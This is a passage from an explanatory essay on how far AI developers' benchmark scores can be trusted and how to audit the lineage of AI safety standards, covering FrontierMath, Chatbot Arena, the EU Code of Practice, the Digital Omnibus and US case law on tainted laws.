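The public release of o3 solved only about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version with much more computation per problem, and the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, also found the released o3 much weaker than the December version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. This supports the explanation that customers got a different model.

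Cheating would not explain the gap very well anyway. A model that had memorised the answers would produce them in both OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests, so memorisation could have inflated both scores without creating much difference between them. The gap is better evidence that the two organisations tested different things. It also shows that 25 per cent was a poor guide to the performance of the product OpenAI later sold.

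A better way to look for memorisation is to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on those whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two later models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
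|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Memorisation should make a model score higher on problems it could have seen than on held-out ones. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored much lower on the problems it could have seen, and Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3 it scored 10 points higher on them, but Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison's main weakness is that the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the rest, which could hide an advantage from memorisation. Testing a rival's model that had seen neither group would show how much they differ in difficulty. These results are also not direct evidence about o3.

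FrontierMath had errors with no obvious connection to its sponsor. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together made up 42 per cent of the benchmark.

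An error in an answer key usually lowers scores, because it makes a correct solution look wrong. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found two problems for which it had wrongly denied OpenAI's models credit. It had once estimated that the models of the time could together solve less than 70 per cent of the benchmark, however often they tried. The errors may account for some of that limit. They were probably lowering every model's scores during the year or more that critics worried OpenAI's access was inflating its own. Few outsiders could have noticed the errors, because they were not allowed to see the problems.

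### Testing many versions and releasing one

The best evidence of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers advertise their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million of these comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the ranking too.

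*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured providers test many versions of a model in private and release only the best. One provider tested 27 versions. This is the same selection problem as in the earlier example of a developer that reports its highest score. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

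The site's operators disputed several of the findings. They said they publish a score only for the model a provider releases, and that new votes quickly remove any selection bias. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

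New votes remove the part of a high score that comes from luck, but not real differences in how much the versions please the site's voters, who may prefer long or flattering answers. A provider that can test 27 versions is more likely to find one that suits those voters, and that version will keep its high ranking even if it is no more useful for other purposes. Willison complains that letting providers withdraw lower scores unpublished encourages them to game the system and deprives the public of useful information about how often they fail.

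In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had gone further by publishing scores for one version of its Llama 4 model and releasing another. LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). His admission is stronger evidence of skewing than anything in the FrontierMath dispute because he had held a senior post at Meta.

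### When outsiders run the same test

If developers often inflated their scores, outsiders who ran the same tests should usually get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It tested one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference between the published score and the score it measured. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one published by a third party. The table shows the other seven, along with two OpenAI scores on FrontierMath.

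| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% |
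| o3 | FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| o3-mini | FrontierMath | 32% | 11% |

Six of the seven developers reported a higher GPQA score than Epoch AI measured, but the gap averaged only about one point and could easily be chance. The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, so it can't rule out inflation elsewhere. Epoch AI also takes money from OpenAI, although that gives it no obvious reason to flatter the other six.

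The gaps on FrontierMath are much larger. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* explains that OpenAI let o3-mini use Python and may have given it more computing time or better supporting software. Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. By contrast, anyone can get the GPQA questions, and there is less room to vary the method. Developers may be more accurate when they know others can easily check their scores. Even Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to Epoch AI's, although LeCun's admission concerned the same family of models.

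Choices about method can affect a result more than any plausible amount of dishonesty. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 99.99 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, got almost the same score when it gave the model an especially powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during a task), but only 63 per cent with its standard harness. Both scores are accurate, and OpenAI advertised the higher one.

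Forlini used archived copies of the launch announcement to show that OpenAI kept changing its figures after publication. Astra's reported rate of hallucinations, or false statements, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and then went back up. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent before OpenAI raised it to 83. Other changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained about two points on a medical benchmark. OpenAI said that scores naturally vary by a few points and that it was correcting them to give its best estimates. The mixture of changes fits that explanation. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had published "barely any details" about its hallucination test, so readers can't tell which of the figures was right.

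### Sponsors whose rivals won

OpenAI's models have not regularly beaten rivals of similar strength on FrontierMath, as they should have if paying for the benchmark gave the company a large advantage. Soon after the corrected FrontierMath came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent of Tier 4, compared with about 75 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). Epoch AI ran both models with the same standard tools. OpenAI regained the lead in September, when it reported 97.6 per cent for Astra.

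A rival also won on a benchmark that OpenAI designed. In September 2025 the company released GDPval, which tests models on realistic work from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. Professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first.

GDPval is good evidence that OpenAI did not rig the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the company's stake had no influence, because OpenAI sells AI to businesses and benefits when people believe AI can do professional work, whichever model does it best. Baack and colleagues argue that developers choose benchmarks partly to tell a story of progress towards machines that can replace human workers. A sponsor can score every model fairly and still influence what people think is worth measuring.

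OpenAI has also criticised its own work. In 2024 it helped to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that its contractors had checked, and the benchmark became one of the most widely used in the industry. In February 2026 the company said that the benchmark had lost its value, because it had found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Like other admissions against a sponsor's interest, this should carry extra weight. But OpenAI lost little by withdrawing its support, because the leading models from several companies had similar scores by then and a high score no longer distinguished any of them.

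### High scores for ability and low scores for danger

Most of this evidence concerns tests on which developers want high scores. But a high score on a test for dangerous abilities can oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so a stake that can raise scores for useful abilities can also lower scores for dangerous ones. Some abilities, such as finding security flaws, are both useful and dangerous.

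A developer can get a low danger score without falsifying anything, by making little effort to bring out the model's ability. Suppose a safety framework required extra safeguards once a model scored 80 per cent on a dangerous task, and that the choice of tools mattered as much as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that used the standard tools would report 63 per cent and release the model without the extra safeguards, even though it would score nearly 100 per cent with the more powerful tools. The developer could defend either choice of tools on technical grounds.

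OpenAI faced a version of this choice with its ExploitBench hacking test. It first reported a score of 5.5 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then raised it to 11.5 per cent. According to Forlini, the company was considering going back to the lower figure because it had used a reasoning level that customers could not buy to get the higher one. The lower figure is the right one for customers, but the higher one is needed to judge how dangerous the model could be if it were stolen or if the company later sold the higher setting.

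Outside testers have shown that a weak test can miss much of a model's ability. In 2024 researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and reported that leading models were poor at exploiting software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, then gave GPT-4 Turbo tools such as a debugger and let it try each problem several times. On one group of tests, the top score rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. Meta had not made GPT-4 Turbo and had no obvious reason to make it look harmless, so its researchers probably underestimated it by accident. A developer that hopes for a low score has even less reason to look for better tools.

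On FrontierMath, where OpenAI wanted a high score, it got a score from o3-mini about three times as high as Epoch AI did. On the hacking tests, outsiders got far better performance from a model than the original testers had. A few cases cannot establish a general rule, and the original testers in the hacking tests were not the model's developer. But these cases show that both kinds of error can be large.

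Researchers have collected much less evidence on danger scores than on ability scores. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in the announcements they studied, but they left out the separate technical documents where developers usually report safety tests. Epoch AI's reassuring comparison covered only science questions. Readers can therefore reasonably trust a developer's score on a public test of ability to within a few points, at least if the developer describes its method, but they can't assume that its danger scores are equally reliable. To judge those, they need to know how hard the developer tried to get a high score, including which tools it gave the model and how many attempts it allowed.

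## How to trace the lineage of an AI standard

Readers cannot rerun a safety framework as they can a benchmark, but they may be able to find its earlier versions and compare them, as Forrest did with the *Pandas* drafts. This is a lineage audit: tracing a document through its drafts, authors, funders and changes of wording to find what it descends from. Forrest's work suggests seven steps:

1. Collect every draft, and find out who wrote it and who paid. Note when each record became public, since some appear late, as the notice of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath did.
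2. Align the versions passage by passage, to confirm that they are versions of one text and to separate what the revisers kept from what they changed.
3. Compare the definitions of the central terms, because a new definition can alter every rule that uses the term.
4. Log each changed term and its effect. Replacing "shall" with "may" matters more than rewriting a preamble.
5. Date each change, and list the outside events that fell between the two versions.
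6. Compare the changes with the sponsor's own papers, and check that the papers came first.
7. List the rival explanations, and work out what each would lead one to find in the record.

Even the first step can be informative. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, chairs an international working group on AI standards. That is a reason to look at the working group's drafts, but not evidence that anything in them favours Huawei.

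### How a program finds shared text

Auditors can do the second step by eye for a textbook, but not for thousands of pages of law. Programs that search for copied text often use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing biological molecules. The algorithm looks for the best-matching passages and ignores the rest of both documents, so it can find one borrowed clause in a long bill.

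A simple version gives 2 points for each pair of identical words, and takes away 1 point for each pair of different words and 1 for each word it has to skip. The program fills in a grid with a row for every word of one text and a column for every word of the other. Each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends at those two words:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

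Here s(i, j) is 2 if word i of the first text is the same as word j of the second, and −1 otherwise. The zero lets the program discard a bad start and begin again. When the grid is full, the program finds the highest score and works back from it until it reaches a zero.

Take two invented clauses:

- "Providers shall take reasonable steps to assess serious risks before release."
- "Developers must take all reasonable steps to assess severe risks before deployment."

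The best alignment runs from "take" to "before":

| First clause | Second clause | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | take | +2 | 2 |
| (skipped) | all | −1 | 1 |
| reasonable | reasonable | +2 | 3 |
| steps | steps | +2 | 5 |
| to | to | +2 | 7 |
| assess | assess | +2 | 9 |
| serious | severe | −1 | 8 |
| risks | risks | +2 | 10 |
| before | before | +2 | 12 |

Swapping "serious" for "severe" barely lowers the score, so the method is good at finding relabelled text. It can't show whether the meaning has changed. If the second clause began "Developers must not take", it would mean the opposite and still score 12, while a full paraphrase could keep the meaning and score close to zero.

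Researchers have used this method on American state laws. Lobby groups circulate model legislation, ready-written text that a legislator can introduce as a bill. In 2016 Matthew Burgess and colleagues described the Legislative Influence Detector, a program that used a search engine to pick out likely pairs of documents and then aligned their text. It found 14,137 cases of text shared between model legislation and state bills, and 45,405 between one bill and another. Legislators evidently copy from each other often, so a bill that matches a lobby group's model may have come by way of another state. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

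Counts like these depend on how high a pair must score to be called a match. Comparing 500,000 bills with 2,000 model texts requires a billion comparisons. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 crossed the threshold, perhaps because both texts contained the same standard legal phrases, the program would report about 10,000 false matches. Researchers can estimate the share of false matches by reading a random sample. If 30 out of 200 matched only because of standard phrases, about 15 per cent of all the matches would be false. Researchers can also estimate how many real copies the program misses by running it on bills whose origin they already know.

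### Discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's rules for such models. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and about 1,000 stakeholders contributed comments. The experts published three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes, so outsiders can follow a single provision through the whole process.

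The list of risks that companies have to assess was one of the most disputed provisions. The table includes four versions: the first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024; the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024); the third draft of 11 March 2025; and the final text, in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

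| Version | Status of discrimination | What a company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | Assess it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five "selected" risks | Assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | One of many optional risks | Decide whether it needs assessing |
| Final text, July 2025 | An example of a risk to fundamental rights | Consider it when listing possible risks, and assess it if it proves systemic |

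The third draft left four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that privacy and child sexual abuse material had already been in a lower category, but that the drafters now called that category optional instead of "additional". They trace the two categories to the first draft, while Corporate Europe Observatory traces them to the second. Two of the three writers were in the stakeholder group, so even close observers can disagree about what changed when. An auditor should therefore work from the drafts.

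In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, offered an explanation for the demotion. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft had sent EU governments confidential papers about the second draft. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. The groups also reported that AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants mostly had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesman denied that anyone had received "structural favouring".

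The companies made the request before the drafters made the change, which fits the groups' account. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or that both borrowed from someone else, such as a trade association. But it does not connect either company to the drafters, because the groups do not show that the companies' own phrases appear in the third draft. They show only that the drafters made the change the companies wanted.

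### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave several reasons of their own, including that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection rules. The digital rights group CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws leave gaps. For example, some apply only to very large online platforms, which many AI developers do not run.

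The drafters also relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Weapons and cyberattacks fit this definition better than discrimination, which simpler software can also cause. Google, Microsoft and the drafters could each have taken this argument from the Act without copying one another. But the drafters had already listed this criterion in December, in the draft that made discrimination a compulsory risk to assess, so the criterion alone cannot explain the change. Either they had begun to apply it more strictly, or something else had changed their minds.

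It is also doubtful that the criterion rules out discrimination. CDT cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. The Act's explanation of systemic risk mentions harmful bias, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the Act, say that this passage comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code, an earlier international code of conduct for AI developers. The drafters thus demoted discrimination even though it appears in both of the Code's sources, the Act and the Hiroshima Code.

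A third reason, and the most interesting for a lineage audit, is that the change would make compliance easy by adopting a safety framework that "many companies are already using". 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from campaign groups and academics to the responsible commissioner, quotes this argument and attributes it to an explainer that the drafters published with the third draft, which cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. The signatories objected that all but one of these frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that many omitted bias.

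If the letter quotes the drafters fairly, they acknowledged that their list came partly from the companies' own policies. That is much better evidence of industry influence than the lobby papers, and it doesn't depend on any secret contact. The companies had decided which risks a safety framework should cover before the EU took up the question. Their choice may still have been right, since weapons and loss of control could do enormous harm. But a reader who treats the Code as independent confirmation that the companies test for the right risks would be counting the companies' opinion twice.

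Another explanation is political. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission had turned to cutting red tape, partly in response to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, the commissioner in charge promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft had been due later that month but came out three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The promise followed criticism from Google and Meta, so the effects of politics and lobbying are hard to separate. Comparing dates doesn't help, because both kinds of pressure grew in the same few weeks.

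### Requests that succeeded and requests that failed

An auditor who looks only for successful requests will overestimate lobbyists' influence. It is fairer to check what happened to every request in a lobby paper. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a short paper from the German parliament's lobby register, criticises the code's second draft on several points. The table compares four of these criticisms with the third draft.

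| Second draft | Lobby paper | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Require only "reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Sample performance indicators | They create perverse incentives | No indicators |
| Companies encouraged to publish their safety documents | Public disclosure is excessive | Publication only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
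| Outside assessment of systemic risks | Should not be mandatory | A stronger requirement |

Three of the four changes went in the direction the paper favored. The shared phrase "reasonable efforts" is weak evidence of influence, because lawyers use it all the time. The change to the indicators is stronger evidence, because the drafters reversed themselves. In December they expected to make the indicators more detailed. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had "sharpened" the reporting duties instead.

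The drafters moved against the paper on outside assessment, an issue that mattered to the companies, so they seem to have weighed the industry's requests rather than just copied them. Four requests from one paper are far too few to show how often the industry got what it asked for. The industry was also divided. *EU AI Act*, from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, argued that the four compulsory risks were themselves a problem because they would shut out smaller developers.

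A full audit would also count the other side's requests. CDT (2024) complained as early as the first draft that the drafters were neglecting fundamental rights in favour of theoretical safety risks. The signatories of the 5Rights letter asked for risks to fundamental rights to return to the "list of types of systemic risk", and the final text lists them under "Types of risks". Anyone who takes the third draft as proof that Google and Microsoft wrote the rules should, by the same reasoning, conclude that campaigners rewrote them. The campaigners may well have had some effect, but the items on the list come almost word for word from the Act's definition of systemic risk, so this match has a common source as well.

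### The Digital Omnibus, article by article

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other digital laws. Two months later the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). They describe their method in one sentence, saying they compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. They set eight proposed changes beside quotations from lobby papers. The Good Lobby (2026) counts seven of the eight as closely aligned with the companies' positions. The exception is a looser rule on automated decisions, which the two groups attribute mainly to insurers.

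Some of the matches are specific. If a company decides that its AI system is not "high-risk", the AI Act still requires it to enter the system in a public database. Dot Europe, a technology lobby group, asked for an end to this requirement, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that imposes it. Google wanted websites to be able to measure their own audiences without asking visitors for consent, and the Commission proposed an exception to allow this. But the Commission had suggested a similar exception in 2017, in a privacy regulation that never became law, so Google may have been repeating the Commission's own idea.

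The same is true of the change to the definition of personal data. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted the law to clarify that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for recipients who cannot reasonably identify anyone from it. The Commission proposed nearly the same thing. It could have taken the idea from the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2025 that such data does not always count as personal data for every recipient.

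The weakest match concerns people's right to see the data that a company holds about them. Google suggested new wording for Article 12(5) of the GDPR, and the Commission later proposed its own. The two versions begin with the same 18 words, which would earn 36 points under the scoring rule above, but all 18 are already in the GDPR. Google's addition would let companies refuse requests that take "disproportionate effort", while the Commission's would let them refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The two groups themselves mention a closer match, a position paper in which the German government asked for the change. Auditors who compare amendments should therefore remove the existing law from both texts before aligning them.

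The comparison mainly lacks a base rate, meaning how often proposals would match lobby papers if nobody had copied anything. Technology companies and their associations ask for many changes. If their papers covered nine out of ten of the changes that a Commission bent on deregulation might consider, about seven of any eight proposals would match a lobby paper even if no official had read one. To estimate the actual base rate, the groups would have to count the requests that the Commission turned down and the proposals that no company had asked for. They would also have to explain how they chose these eight.

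None of this shows that lobbying had no effect, and companies would be unlikely to spend €151 million a year on it in Brussels if they thought it had none. Comparing positions can show only who had asked for a proposal and would benefit from it. Copying leaves other traces, such as an unusual phrase, a wrong cross-reference or an example that makes sense only in the original, but the groups do not report any of these. Scholars who study manuscripts have long used shared mistakes to work out which copy descends from which, because two writers can easily be right independently but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake.

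A proposal can also change before it becomes law. In March 2026 the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position for the AI part of the package. They restored the duty to register exempted systems and a stricter test for using sensitive data to detect bias, but kept the delay that the companies had asked for in the rules on high-risk systems. Finding out how much of the law came from lobbyists requires repeating the comparison with each later version.

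### When safety institutes changed their names

Two governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Critics could suspect either that the old work continued under a new name or that the institutes were retreating from safety. An auditor can find out by comparing what each institute said it would do before and after the renaming.

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and gave it four subjects to study: dangerous abilities that have both civilian and military uses, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Biased outputs and discrimination came under effects on society. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

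Most of the institute's work continued under its new name. In July 2025, for example, it launched a £15 million programme to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Many people would call that subject safety rather than security, and might have expected the institute to drop it, judging by the new name alone. But the change was more than rebranding, because the institute did drop bias as a subject, as the government had openly announced.

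The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its voluntary agreements with AI developers and its tests for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Its tests are similar to the old institute's, but the centre now has an interest in how American products compare with Chinese ones, so a reader should check its comparisons more carefully than its predecessor's.

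The British institute stopped focusing on bias less than a month before the EU's drafters made assessing the risk of discrimination optional. Both decisions followed the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where US Vice-President JD Vance warned that regulation could kill the technology, and both governments wanted AI companies to invest. Two texts can change in the same direction at the same time because their writers face the same pressures, even if neither copied the other.

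### Records that auditors cannot demand

People who audit AI standards cannot subpoena drafts the way the parents' lawyers did in Dover. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl relied on interviews, leaked papers, lobby registers and replies to public consultations. They could show what companies had asked for, but not what officials and drafters did with those requests.

Consultants hold part of the missing record for the Code of Practice. The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to support the drafting. Insiders told the two groups that the consultants reviewed or summarised stakeholders' written comments. The summaries could show which requests reached the drafters, and in what form. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that Wavestone won a partner award from Microsoft while working on the Code, and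 that the groups planned to complain to the EU's Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had carried out.

The final months of drafting are also hard to trace, because the drafters published no drafts between March and July 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in this period. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, several members of the European Parliament then complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and said that most AI developers had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament had not. One of them, Brando Benifei,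 also said lawmakers had secured important protections for fundamental rights. A technology lobby group still called the result too prescriptive. Without the intermediate versions, outsiders can't tell who obtained which change.

Companies' safety frameworks are even harder to trace, because outsiders normally see only the published versions. Two companies' frameworks may share wording even though neither company copied the other. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template framework that anyone may reuse. It draws mainly on the EU's Code, and also on METR's survey of what existing frameworks have in common. The Code's drafters had themselves looked to the companies' frameworks. A sentence could therefore pass from one company's policy into the Code, then into METR's template, and then into the policy of a rival that had never read the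 original.

The final Code should make such histories easier to follow. Companies that sign it have to keep a dated log of how and why they change their safety frameworks, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each version. The office can then compare versions that the public may see only in part. But each log will be the company's own account of its reasons, and the drafts it rejected will stay in its files.

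## When a later version no longer carries the faults of an earlier one

A safety rule that began as a company's draft may no longer have the draft's faults. Judge Jones wrote that intelligent design "cannot uncouple itself" from creationism, which implies that some ideas can be separated from their origins. He did not have to say how, because the publisher of *Pandas* had changed the book so little. Other American judges have had to decide when a revised law is free of the earlier version's faults, and their reasoning is useful for AI rules that began with a company.

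### Laws with a tainted past

In 1901 the president of Alabama's constitutional convention told the delegates that they were there to establish white supremacy. They took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime "involving moral turpitude", a vague category they expected to catch more black people than white. By 1985 courts had struck down the constitution's more blatant provisions, and the state argued that what remained was harmless. In *Hunter v. Underwood*, the Supreme Court ruled against the state without a dissent, because the rule had a racist purpose and still had the intended effect. The justices left open whether Alabama could pass the same rule again for better reasons. *Unconstitutionally Illegitimate Discrimination* notes that judges sometimes suggest this is possible. In 1996 Alabama's voters approved a new version that covered only felonies, and in 2023 a federal appeals court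 held that the new vote had removed the taint.

Three months before the Dover trial, the Supreme Court decided *McCreary County v. ACLU* (2005), a case about a display that officials had revised twice. Two Kentucky counties hung the Ten Commandments in their courthouses. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued, they added other documents with religious passages. After a judge ordered that display down, they put up a third, which set the Commandments among the Magna Carta, the Declaration of Independence and other texts. The counties said its purpose was to teach the foundations of American law. Justice Souter, who later wrote the Exxon footnote, rejected that explanation for a 5–4 majority, writing that "the world is not made brand new every morning". The counties had not withdrawn the religious resolutions behind the second display. But Souter added that their past actions would not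 forever taint anything they did on the subject.

The Court was more forgiving in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018). A lower court had found that Texas legislators drew discriminatory election maps in 2011. In 2013 the legislature replaced them with a federal court's temporary maps, which kept parts of the old ones. The lower court held that the legislature had not purged the taint of the earlier discrimination. Justice Alito wrote for another 5–4 majority that past discrimination does not condemn a later law "in the manner of original sin", and that the challengers had to prove that the 2013 legislature intended to discriminate.

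The day after *Abbott*, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the same five justices upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. As a candidate, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, and courts had blocked two earlier versions of the policy. The majority upheld the third because its text did not mention religion, government agencies had reviewed each country's security practices, and national security was a plausible reason for it. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the third version a "repackaging."

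*Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) struck down a rule that let juries convict without being unanimous. Louisiana adopted the rule in 1898, at a convention that also set out to secure white supremacy, and kept it in a new constitution in 1974, raising the number of votes needed from nine to ten out of twelve. The Court held that the Constitution requires unanimity, which was reason enough to strike the rule down whatever its history. The majority recounted the history anyway, and Alito objected in dissent. He accused the majority of "ad hominem rhetoric" and pointed out that Britain's Parliament had also allowed non-unanimous verdicts, for reasons unrelated to race. Two months later, in a case about a Montana rule with anti-Catholic roots, he said that because he had lost this argument, origins counted there too.

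It is hard to find one rule in these cases. The Kentucky counties lost with their third version, but the Trump administration won with its third, partly because judges defer to presidents on national security. Araiza (2023) reports that the law professor Rebecca Aviel, who calls the practice "second-bite lawmaking", also found the Court's decisions inconsistent.

### Purging and laundering

Murray (2022) gives a more systematic account in *Discriminatory Taint*, defining taint as "an objectively ascertainable relationship between an earlier policy and a later, similar policy". He wants courts to be able to distinguish a policy purged of its past from one its makers have only laundered. He thinks the relationship can matter even if nobody now involved has bad intentions. His opening examples include the travel ban, the Louisiana juries, the Texas maps, and a city that closes its swimming pools,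 supposedly to save money, after a court forbids it to segregate them.

His idea and the five cases suggest three things to check. The first is whether the content has changed. The wording of Kentucky's display changed a good deal, but every version included the Commandments. The second is whether different people, with different interests, reconsidered the policy and were free to reject it. Texas had a new legislature in 2013, and Louisiana had new delegates in 1974. In *Ramos*, Sotomayor thought that new people were not enough, and that a legislature might have to confront a law's past to escape it. The third is whether there is a reason for the policy that does not depend on the original motive. *Trump v. Hawaii* shows that this check is weak if the reason only has to be plausible, since almost any government can think of a plausible reason.

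All five cases concern a government's purpose, which limits how far their lessons apply to AI rules. A purpose can change as soon as new people take over, but a safety threshold that is too high will still be too high after an honest legislature copies it. Alito's British example is therefore weaker as a legal objection than as a point about truth. Louisiana's jury rule could be unlawful because of its purpose even though an identical British rule was lawful, but the delegates' motives in 1898 are not evidence of how often such juries convict innocent people.

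For someone deciding what to believe, a change of content matters most, provided it removes the fault. An independent reason also matters if it is a good one. New decision-makers matter less directly. They may spot an error that the original authors missed or had reason to leave in, but only if they look for it.

*Pandas* did badly on all three counts. Its definition barely changed, the same publisher controlled both versions, and the only new reason for the wording was a court decision that made the old wording unusable in schools.

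### Two rival ballot measures on chatbots

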